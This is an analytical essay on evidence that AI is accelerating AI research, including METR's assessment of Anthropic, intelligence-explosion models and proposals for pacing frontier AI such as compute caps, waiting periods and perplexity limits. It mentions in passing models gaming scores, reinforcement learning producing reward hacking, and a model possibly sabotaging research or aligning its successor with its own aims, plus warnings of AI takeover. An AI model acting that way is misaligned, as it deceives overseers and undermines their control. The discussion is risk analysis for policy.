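| Fourth | 5 | 23 |
| Fifth | 4 | 29 |
| All five | 3 years | 8 years |

In the first case, efficiency would become infinite after four years, so something the example leaves out must eventually stop the growth. In the second, progress slows even though AI does all the work.

The equation for algorithmic progress gives the same result. The percentage growth of efficiency, *A*, was proportional to research input raised to the power λ, divided by *A*^β. If the input is now AI researchers, and their number is proportional to the stock of chips, *K*, times the efficiency with which the chips run them, then

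$$\text{percentage growth of } A \propto \frac{(KA)^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}} = K^{\lambda}A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β. The number of chips doesn't affect whether growth accelerates, but it affects how fast the whole process goes.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on whether the loop has started is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

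METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also covers unreleased models. Scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

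Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of doing the analysis give results from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or its models less tuned to the tests than its rivals'.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's staff were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, while other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. They also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

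Outsiders can't check most of this. METR writes that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks, which matters most for an explosion. METR could state its main conclusions freely and tell readers that important evidence was missing. It warned that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so the full version might not settle the matter.

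An earlier disclosure gives some reason to want the full version anyway. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private text was less definite, with a central estimate just below two and a figure above two described as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private text.

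The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a doubling that is plausibly due to AI. Ajeya Cotra judges in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic has already crossed it. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the review.

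### How much faster the researchers would have to be

If AI is doubling the pace of progress, it must be speeding up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra works this out in stages. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. If researchers' work and experiments matter equally in finding those methods, and the compute for experiments also stays on its old path, then

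$$\text{speed-up in work} = (\text{speed-up in methods})^2 \approx 4 \text{ to } 9$$

Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the speed-up in work must keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra's guess for today is about tenfold, as if every researcher had ten days to work in each calendar day. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

Other figures are much lower. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent in the spring thought that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question's wording, and METR saw tentative reasons to think even that was too high. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code as before 2025. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers from this that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output, under standard economic assumptions and if the code is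 as good as it used to be. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

The gap may be due to better models since the spring, differences between workplaces, or how badly people judge their own productivity. Which explanation is right matters a lot. By Cotra's arithmetic, a twofold gain in researchers' work would make methods improve only 1.4 times as fast and speed up overall progress by about a quarter. In that case, AI could not be the main cause of a doubling in the pace of overall progress.

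### Other explanations for the speed-up

One rival explanation is that Anthropic was late in adopting a change OpenAI had already made. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed when it introduced reasoning models in 2024, while Anthropic's didn't double until late 2025. Each company has sped up only once. Nobody credited coding agents with the first doubling, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

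A change in training methods should move a company onto a steeper line and leave it there, whereas a feedback loop should make the line curve upward. The public scores since late 2025 are too few and too noisy to distinguish the two. METR's view that AI causes most of the *current* acceleration is compatible with nostalgebraist's account of how it started, but METR's reasons are redacted.

The data also fit a less smooth history. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that the data fit quite well with a single jump in scores, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a rise 1.63 times as fast as before. A jump alone doesn't fit the data, because the unreleased models since then have continued above the old trend.

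The objection that bears most on the choice between chips and ideas comes from Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, their company has a strong incentive to give them more chips for testing. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

$$\text{software progress} \propto \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{research compute}^{0.45}$$

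If AI makes labour four times as productive, progress becomes 2.1 times as fast with the same chips, and four times as fast if the company also quadruples research compute. Allowing for such an increase in compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below one half. METR's confidence about compute doesn't rule this out, because that confidence is about training compute and the extra chips would go to experiments.

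How much of the speed-up to credit to AI rather than to extra chips is partly an accounting choice, since Anthropic would have added the chips because of what AI could do with them. But the split matters for the prospect of an intelligence explosion. If much of the speed-up came from the chips, the feedback loop would be weaker without them.

### Research that a laboratory buys by the day

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how coding agents are speeding up the company's research and where they still fall short. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. Their results are very uneven. They succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but fail 75% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI says humans are "still central to AI development".

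These figures don't mean that AI can do 46% of the research, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over and presumably pick ones they expect an agent to manage. As agents improve, researchers will give them harder tasks, which could hold the success rate down even as agents do more of the work. Many of the decisions that determine a project's direction also aren't four-hour tasks.

The costs may be more informative. Some of OpenAI's researchers use up to $23,000 worth of AI a day. A laboratory used to get more research done by hiring people, which took months and depended on who was available. Now it can get some of that additional research done by running more chips.

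### The forecasts

Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. METR's report persuaded many people who had discounted such statements from the companies. In the AI Futures Project's revised forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from the report that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

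They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather keep it and fire all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Several methods give roughly the same time. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Doing the same with Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does gives late 2027, and with staff's estimates of their own speed-up, mid-2028. The group's full model gives a median of February 2027 when restricted to simulated histories in which AI's contribution is now 1.7-fold. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods rely heavily on METR's estimate, Anthropic's disclosures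 and self-reports. Restricting the full model in this way also doesn't fix whatever made it fail, and Lifland and colleagues say they could not reach firm conclusions about what had gone wrong.

Their earlier work shows how much such forecasts can change. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the group's scenario of a rapid takeoff. By November, they estimated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Both findings can be right because they use different measures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the new forecast goes somewhat too far and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little below 50%. Christiano, who came up with the idea of clawback, now expects very rapid progress soon, thinks an AI takeover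 is possible within 6 to 12 months, and calls for a pause.

In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) takes METR's report as strong evidence that AI will soon do all of AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate to superintelligence. Each gain in capability clearly increases the amount of useful research AI does by much more than he had realised, but it is less clear how much progress that extra research would produce on a fixed stock of chips.

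### What might slow the loop down

Experiments are the most obvious limit, because even the fastest researchers have to wait for machines to run them. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, expects the bottleneck to shift to hardware and to checking results. Davidson argues that the speed-up so far already refutes economists who thought a shortage of compute would cancel most of the benefit of extra labour, though he finds it plausible that the shortage will limit progress a little later. If Tadepalli is right that research compute grew alongside labour, the speed-up is weaker evidence against those economists, because nobody has yet seen what happens when the number of AI researchers grows without more chips.

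Adding researchers also doesn't help unless they have separate work to do. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. Its productivity won't double in ten minutes, however many engineers work on it, because they have to find, install and test improvements in sequence. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since each copy can start with everything the others know. But copies also share the same biases, so a hundred copies of Einstein might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein working with one Bohr.

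Trammell's model adds a ceiling on how much research people or AI can usefully do at once, and the outcome depends on how fast better tools raise it. In the earlier example, each doubling of efficiency took 1.5 times as much research as the last and doubled the number of researchers. If the ceiling also doubles each time, it makes no difference. If it rises only 1.6-fold, the second doubling takes just over 11 months instead of 9, so progress still accelerates, but slowly. If it rises 1.5-fold, every doubling takes a year and there is no explosion. Researchers have barely studied how fast the ceiling rises in practice. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when the extra agents stop helping.

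The third limit is judgement about which results matter. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) divides research into steps. AI runs many small experiments and picks the best result. Somebody then tries it at full scale, where only part of the gain survives. Finally, the improved score has to reflect something people want, such as a more useful or more inventive model. AI can practise predicting what will survive at full scale, because it can soon check its predictions against the large run. Judging whether a better score means a better model is much harder to practise, because finding out can take months of real use, and a model may have learned to game the score.

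The model is adapted from one by the AI Futures Project, which measures research judgement in standard deviations among human researchers. Someone one standard deviation above average is better than about 84% of them, and someone three above is better than all but one or two in a thousand. If both kinds of judgement improve by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, AI that beats top experts at nearly everything arrives in June 2027. If judgement about real value improves by only 0.5 standard deviations, it arrives in February 2029.

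Nobody has measured either rate, and ronbodkin chose the slower one because the skill seems hard to train. But the 20-month difference shows how much the forecasts depend on an ability that the best evidence barely covers. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, where one would expect AI to improve fastest. Compute grows by about 180% a year in both versions, so neither describes a takeoff with a fixed stock of chips. Even the slower version ends in just over two years.

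### What chips bought earlier do to the takeoff

If a laboratory moves half its chips from serving customers to research, raising research's share from a quarter to three quarters, it can run three times as many AI researchers almost at once. Nobody would have called those chips an overhang beforehand, because they were all in use. Capability could have risen steadily for years while the laboratory accumulated them, so steady progress so far is only weak evidence that a jump won't follow.

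This example shows how much the source of a speed-up matters once AI does the research. Suppose AI takes over all research a year from now. As in the accelerating case above, each doubling of efficiency needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, and the first would take a year on today's chips. The stock of chips doubles every seven months, as the world's supply was doing in mid-2026. The takeoff ends when methods are 32 times as efficient.

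| | AI takes over research | Length of takeoff | End of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | in 12 months | 7.5 months | in 19.5 months |
| Better methods let AI take over a year sooner | now | 15.5 months | in 15.5 months |
| The stock of chips is twice as large throughout | in 12 months | 4.4 months | in 16.4 months |

Both speed-ups make the takeoff end three or four months sooner. But better methods double its length, because it begins while chips are still scarce, whereas extra chips shorten it by about 40%. In reality, the extra chips would probably also help AI take over research sooner. The people who bought the extra chips might have seen only steady growth before the takeoff, and the surge that followed would look like the result of better algorithms.

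So a version of the overhang argument survives. In the second row, AI takes over research 12 months sooner but the takeoff ends only 4 months sooner, so the takeoff lasts 8 months longer. That recovers two thirds of the 12 months lost before it, which is worthwhile if a month during the takeoff is worth more than a month and a half now.

The argument depends on three demanding conditions. The speed-up has to come from ideas rather than chips, although researchers have usually needed chips to find their best ideas. It must not attract investment in more data centres, as ChatGPT did. And the early discoveries must leave less for AI to find later, though they could just as well open up new lines of research.

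Above all, the loop has to be slow enough for the scarcity of chips to matter. If the first doubling would take one month on today's chips instead of twelve, starting a year sooner lengthens the takeoff from about four weeks to about twelve weeks and brings its end ten months closer. The clawback falls to 0.15, so time during the takeoff would have to be worth nearly seven times as much as time now to justify starting sooner. Someone who favours speed should therefore hope that the limits on experiments, parallel work and judgement keep the loop slow.

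There may be little AI progress left to bring forward. If AI takes over research in 2027, a speed-up today can add at most some months of slower takeoff, and it takes away months in which people could study the first models worth studying. The argument was better suited to a time when automated research was a decade away and almost nobody was buying chips for AI.

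## Which ways of slowing AI stretch the takeoff, and which only postpone it?

If hurrying now can gain little extra time, people who want more of it have to slow AI down. One objection is that a limit could create an overhang, because chips and methods may keep improving while it is in force, and developers could then use all of that improvement at once when it ends. People have made this argument against pauses since at least 2023, when an open letter asked laboratories for a six-month pause in training models more capable than GPT-4.

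The debate in 2026 is mostly about pacing. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) describes a pause as halting progress and resuming it later in a worse position, and pacing as choosing how fast to go. Leicht adds that nobody yet knows what pacing would mean in practice.

A limit postpones the takeoff if everything happens later but at the same speed, and stretches it if the takeoff lasts longer. Postponement has some value, since laws, security and theoretical research can advance in the meantime. But if people learn much more from strong models than from weak ones, a month of stretching is worth more than a month of postponement.

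### The rebound after a pause

Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year. Suppose also that safety researchers start to learn a great deal once models have 100 times today's effective compute, and that a model with 10,000 times today's is dangerous. If nothing limits this growth, the useful period for safety research begins in two years and lasts for two more.

Suppose a pause forbids anyone to build a better model than today's best, while chips and methods keep improving. The table shows what happens if developers return to the old pace afterwards, or if they catch up fully with where they would have been without the pause. It also shows a lasting limit under which each tenfold gain takes two years instead of one.

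| | Useful period begins | Dangerous model arrives | Time in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | Year 2 | Year 4 | 2 years |
| One-year pause now, then the old pace | Year 3 | Year 5 | 2 years |
| One-year pause now, then full catch-up | Year 2 | Year 4 | 2 years |
| Three-year pause now, then full catch-up | Year 3 | Year 4 | 1 year |
| Lasting limit from now on | Year 4 | Year 8 | 4 years |
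| Lasting limit from year 2 on | Year 2 | Year 6 | 4 years |

The one-year pause at best postpones the takeoff. With full catch-up, models improve tenfold overnight when the pause ends, which erases the delay. The three-year pause with full catch-up is worse than no pause, because developers jump to 1,000 times today's level and skip half of the useful period. Only the lasting limits stretch the takeoff. Starting the limit now rather than in year 2 postpones the useful period by two years but doesn't lengthen it.

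Felipe Calero argues in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that a short early pause only postpones the takeoff, whereas a limit that stays in force while AI passes through the most useful levels of capability stretches it. If a pause ends before AI reaches those levels, a long pause does more harm than a short one. The harm is also greater if the pause ends just before AI reaches them, because the rebound that follows will still be under way.

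Nobody knows exactly where the useful levels are, so Calero prefers limits that a regulator can tighten or loosen. He still thinks a full pause could make sense if the danger begins abruptly and without warning, or if preparing for it takes so long that even slow progress would be too fast.

### Would progress really catch up?

Zach Stein-Perlman argues in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* that a limit leads to a rebound only if it ends suddenly and developers can get back to roughly where they would have been without it.

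A limit might end suddenly because the law expires on a fixed date, a court strikes it down, or the government drops it for fear of a rival country's progress. Stein-Perlman therefore recommends a ceiling on training compute that rises gradually, or safety tests for large training runs, rather than a ceiling that ends suddenly. He also notes that some ways of slowing AI cannot cause this kind of rebound. If compute becomes more expensive, for example, developers have no stock of cheap compute to draw on later.

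On the second condition, he expects developers to catch up partly after a pause, but doesn't know how much. Developers learn from each training run, so a run of 10²⁸ operations would go better if they had finished one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. Progress also brings in customers, investors, skilled staff and data, and a pause interrupts all of these. Data centres take time to build, so a developer that stopped building them during a pause couldn't make up for it in a month.

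The same uncertainty applies to a lab that pauses alone. If it can catch up fully afterwards, it keeps its lead, but the pause gains the world little time. So critics who expect a complete rebound can't also assume that the lab would fall permanently behind.

The rebound argument also depends on the assumption that hardware will keep improving whatever happens to AI. That was reasonable when video games and ordinary computing paid for most of the progress in chips. Now AI companies pay for much of it, and their demand is also leading to new power plants. If a limit made AI less profitable, companies would order fewer chips, and chipmakers would build fewer factories.

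Calero accepts this for long limits but not for short ones. Factories won't change their plans because of a six-month pause. A five-year limit on research compute is different, because chipmakers reduce their costs partly by learning from high-volume production. He isn't sure how large the effect is, which depends on how far companies have already committed to buying chips.

The reply is strongest against a complete halt. Most of the 2026 proposals would restrict only companies' research and let them sell as much AI as they like, so demand for chips could stay high. If chips were as scarce as they were in 2026, customers would probably take up all the chips no longer used for research. But the chips' owners could move them back to research on the day the limit ended.

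### The proposals of late 2026

In his November essay, Amodei argues for slowing AI enough to get safely through the "most treacherous stretch of the journey", but he rejects stopping or pausing it as "both infeasible and undesirable". He outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and measures to pace frontier AI development.

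Under the speed limit, a company that finished a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models, and an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day version. It has also delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks, though its other research continues.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping research compute instead. From January 2027, a company could use at most 15% of its compute to make AI more capable. The company in the paper's example now uses 64% for this and 19% to serve customers. Under the cap, most of the freed compute would go to serving customers and to safety work.

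| Limit | What it restricts | Modelled delay |
|---|---|---|
| 15% cap on research compute from January 2027 | Experiments, AI researchers and training, all at once | About a year to the intelligence explosion |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | The quality of the AI that does research | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
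| Waiting period of 14 days, kept up throughout takeoff | The same | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks |
| Pretraining delayed by six weeks | One stage of one model's training | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |

The last three rows come from Lifland and are medians of wide distributions. The 60-to-90-day figures are based on the generous assumptions that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, whereas Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities".

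The waiting periods both postpone the takeoff and stretch it. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, AI takes over research about two months later, and the time from then until nearly all white-collar work is automated grows by another 1.5 to 3 months. A 14-day wait postpones the takeoff by about two weeks and stretches it by about two weeks.

A waiting period has more effect the faster AI improves, so it slows progress only a little before a takeoff and much more in the middle of one. Suppose a laboratory may use only models at least 75 days old. If AI's contribution to research doubles every six months, a 75-day-old model contributes about 25% less than the newest one. If it doubles every month, the older model contributes over 80% less. In practice, the wait would also help prevent such fast doubling.

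The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) suggests a much longer wait, perhaps nine months, and lists other advantages. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself can easily accept the rule, because if they are right it would hardly matter. The public would get each model before its developer could use it for research, which reverses the usual order. The wait would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage AI research or align its successor with its own aims.

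A cap on research compute slows progress from its first day, but if it is set at a constant percentage, most of the delay comes while models are still fairly weak. The AI Futures Project expects that starting a cap earlier would mainly delay AI that can do all of a laboratory's programming, and would lengthen the takeoff by less. An early cap therefore partly just postpones the takeoff, though it lets governments and companies practise before the stakes are higher.

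In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), elifland and romeo, members of the same group, rate caps about equal to waiting periods or slightly better. Ignoring politics, they would combine the two, because a cap takes effect immediately and a waiting period takes effect later.

The pretraining delay has little effect because researchers keep finding better methods during the six weeks, and the postponed run can use them when it begins. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, but if the true figure is anywhere near two or three days, the laboratory makes up more than 90% of the delay. A laboratory could still use the six weeks to improve security or investigate a model, which was Anthropic's stated purpose.

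*Beware delaying public deployment* (July 2026) warns against delaying a model's public release unless the developer also delays building the next model and using the current one internally, because otherwise the delay slows only outsiders.

### One group's model

Lifland, Larsen and Dean all work at the AI Futures Project, and every delay in the table comes from that group's model. The figures agree for that reason, so they don't confirm one another. The model had also badly underestimated AI's recent speed-up before the group revised its forecast in November.

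Changing a single assumption can matter more than any of the policies. The slower growth in research judgement that ronbodkin assumed adds 20 months, more than any delay in the table.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by a different group, comes closest to an independent check. It also finds that restricting compute slows AI a great deal, but its model rules out a software intelligence explosion and so can't test a waiting period. The ranking of the limits by how much they slow AI seems more reliable than the estimates in months, because a rule that restricts all of a laboratory's research should slow it more than a rule that delays one training run, whatever the details of the model.

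### What a tenfold cut would do

In a modified version of the AI Futures Project's model, permanently cutting a laboratory's research compute to a tenth makes the rest of the takeoff take about six times as long as it would with the uncut stock of chips (80% range: 3.5 to 8). The cut is spread evenly over experiments, running AI researchers and training.

One might expect it to take ten times as long. It doesn't, because capability depends on methods as well as chips, and research responds less than proportionally to compute. To see how the sum works, treat a laboratory's progress as one continuous training run. Let *E* be the effective compute that has gone into its best model so far, *T* the training compute it adds each year and *S* the efficiency of its methods. Then

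$$\text{growth rate of } E = \frac{T S}{E}$$

The methods improve according to the same kind of equation as before:

$$\text{growth rate of } S \propto \frac{(\text{research compute})^{e}}{S^{b}}$$

Here *e* measures how strongly research responds to compute, and *b* measures how fast new ideas get harder to find.

Right after the cut, *T* falls to a tenth of its previous value, so progress is a tenth as fast. Progress then speeds up somewhat, because methods keep improving, until capability and methods grow at the same rate. We call the lasting slowdown *N* and compare the two laboratories, with and without the cut, when their models are equally capable.

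The laboratory with the cut has a tenth of the training compute but progresses at 1/*N* of the other's speed, not a tenth. By the first equation, its methods must be 10/*N* times as efficient. It took longer to reach this level of capability, using better methods and fewer chips.

Two things now slow its research. The loss of compute divides research output by 10^*e*. And because its methods are already better, further improvements are harder to find, which divides their growth by (10/*N*)^*b*. Together these must produce the slowdown *N*:

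$$N = 10^{e}\left(\frac{10}{N}\right)^{b}$$

Solving for *N* gives

$$N = 10^{\frac{b+e}{1+b}}$$

With illustrative values of *b* = 0.8 and *e* = 0.6, the exponent is 1.4/1.8, or about 0.78, and *N* is 6.0. We can check this step by step. Losing compute slows research about fourfold. The laboratory's methods are 10/6, or 1.67, times as efficient as the other's, which makes the next improvement 1.5 times as hard to find. Multiplying 4 by 1.5 gives 6, which matches *N*.

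If ideas got harder to find extremely fast, better methods could hardly make up for missing chips, and the slowdown would approach tenfold. If ideas didn't get harder to find at all, the slowdown would be only fourfold, matching the loss of research output. Much of the uncertainty in the 3.5-to-8 range comes from not knowing how fast methods are improving today. The estimate of *e* also rests on a poll of AI researchers, which is weak evidence. A cut made about two years before AI could do all of a laboratory's programming would slow progress somewhat less, by a median of about fivefold.

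The formula also accounts for the one-year delay from the 15% cap. Going from 64% to 15% of compute is a 4.3-fold cut, which slows progress about threefold with the same *b* and *e*. A laboratory six months away from an intelligence explosion would then need about 18 months, a year longer. The comparison is rough because the formula holds the stock of chips constant, while in reality it keeps growing.

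A cut like this stretches the takeoff in the full sense because it multiplies the time between any two levels of capability, but only for as long as the cut lasts.

### What piles up during a long slowdown

Chips are the main worry here. In its scenario *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project imagines that the United States and China agree around 2030 to stop improving AI software just short of an intelligence explosion, while they go on building data centres. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* works out what would happen if the agreement broke down. Compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and by the AI Futures Project's own estimate each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. (This is roughly the sixfold result run backwards.)

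An explosion in 2033 would therefore be 25 times (5 × 5) as fast as one in 2030, and an explosion in 2040 would be about 600 times as fast. If it would have taken a year in 2030, it would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to start one.

To deter violations, the plan would leave each side able to destroy the other's data centres. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat, because it would lose its own data centres in return and might not even improve its chances in the race that followed. How much the extra chips matter depends on what would happen without an agreement. Someone who thinks an ordinary intelligence explosion is almost certain to end in catastrophe would see little added harm in a faster one. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an explosion, the agreement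 could create a new danger.

Forethought leans towards the opposite plan of banning new chip factories and data centres while letting software improve slowly. If that turned out badly, governments could still add chips later, whereas nobody would want to destroy existing data centres. The plan has serious drawbacks. Better software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do. Developers with little compute may also turn to smaller models whose reasoning nobody can follow, instead of large ones that reason in readable words.

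Shorter limits have a milder version of this problem. At its mid-2026 growth rate, the world's stock of AI chips would grow about 3.3-fold during a one-year cap. If each tenfold increase in chips makes a takeoff five times as fast, a takeoff that would last a year on today's chips would last about five months on next year's. A cap that ended suddenly after a year would therefore postpone the takeoff and shorten it. Larsen and Dean don't intend this, since they want people to use the year to set up something more durable.

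Calero recommends a tax on research compute below the level of the cap, partly for this reason. As AI becomes more valuable, companies are willing to pay more of the tax, so capability grows a little and less pressure builds up. For the same reason, the tax slows progress less over time. He also points out that a long slowdown makes the forbidden level cheaper to reach every year, so more developers can reach it and breaking the rule becomes more tempting.

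### Limits that move the effort elsewhere

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits on capability itself, measured by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text after pretraining. A model that can only narrow the next fragment of text to four equally likely options has a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

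OpenAI measures its models' loss on its own code, which it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open problems in mathematics when it reached about 0.76. Under the chief scientist's proposal, laboratories would agree on a series of limits for this loss, and none would cross a limit until its ability to monitor AI reached a particular milestone.

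One advantage of such a limit over a fixed delay is that it adds time at the level of capability its designers choose, and for as long as the safety work takes. It also accounts for better methods, which a limit on compute misses. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a METR employee makes this point in favour of the measure, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

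Training compute has become a poor guide to how capable a model is. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curve and reveals three very strong internal models") reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and in many cases far fewer. A law against training runs above that size would have allowed most of them.

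But perplexity depends only on pretraining, so it doesn't register the later stage of reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out this weakness in his reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomes the proposal, publishes Anthropic's own loss curve and calls loss an excellent research tool. But if laboratories limit only pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he warns "may be a more dangerous path".

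A perplexity limit would not have stopped the gain in capability from GPT-4o to o1, the first reasoning model. The two OpenAI models have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. If a point on that index is worth about as much as a point on the Epoch index, the gap is roughly a year of progress at the recent pace.

A limit on pretraining alone could shift progress toward reinforcement learning, which has been the source of much reward hacking. People could then get more time with models that are no weaker and are harder to trust. Pachocki allowed for other measurements alongside perplexity, so the two companies may disagree less than the exchange suggests. Their scores aren't yet comparable, because each company tests its models on its own code.

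A cap on research compute leaves developers fewer alternatives, since they need chips to improve either stage of training. It would still push them towards research that needs more thought and fewer experiments. Calero would add a separate cap on single training runs, so that a company couldn't put its whole allowance into one model. He notes that a cap set at the same level for every company holds back only the leaders, which narrows their lead.

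*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking compute for safety research from customers with taking it from capability research. Only the second delays the end of the takeoff. Yet in the main version of the model, taking compute only from customers, mostly early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The best rule tested that also slows capability research lowers it by less than one additional percentage point.

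This result challenges the view that stretching the takeoff matters most. People may gain more from doing much more safety research than from having more time to do it. But the result depends on safety research producing reliable protection when it gets more chips, and nobody has measured whether it does. The model also limits how long a regulator may delay any level of capability, so it can't show what a much longer slowdown would achieve.

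### Would China overtake?

The American lead in models is only a matter of months, so if only American companies slow down, Chinese companies may catch up and build dangerous AI first. The limit would then stretch the American takeoff without stretching the world's. Amodei makes a similar argument as one of his reasons for rejecting a pause, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

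In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), written for the research group Forethought, Avi Parrack thinks the objection focuses on the wrong lead and that the American advantage that matters is in compute. The United States has about nine times as much compute as China, and a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion to compute, so Parrack estimates that the American laboratory's research is about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability.

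An American laboratory could therefore give up some of that speed without falling behind. If it cut its research compute 3.5-fold, it would do research about as fast as its Chinese rival. The 15% cap would cut research compute 4.3-fold for the company in Larsen and Dean's example. If the Chinese laboratory also put 64% of its compute into research, the capped American one would have about four fifths as much research compute and would progress about 10% more slowly. On these assumptions it would lose roughly a month of its lead each year, which seems tolerable.

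The compute advantage also applies to using AI. Suppose China has one unit of compute, the United States has nine, and China spends half a unit on research. A single American project could match that research with half a unit. The United States would then have 8.5 units left for running AI in its economy and armed forces, 17 times China's remaining half unit.

Parrack gives two more reasons why slowing down might have smaller drawbacks than it seems. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and a steadier pace might prevent some of these setbacks. A lead is also worth little if a foreign government can steal the models. AI labs aren't on course to protect them against a determined state, and slower progress would give the labs time to improve their security. The AI Futures Project adds that slower progress at the American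 frontier would also slow the Chinese companies that learn from it.

The argument has weak points, several of which Parrack discusses. China might pool its chips in one project while American companies kept theirs separate. If five American companies shared the nine units equally, each would have only 1.8 times as much compute as the Chinese project. Export controls might fail, or China might make many more chips itself. The United States might also misjudge the gap and notice too late that it had lost the lead. None of these problems rules out a modest slowdown today, but each limits how long one country could keep it up.

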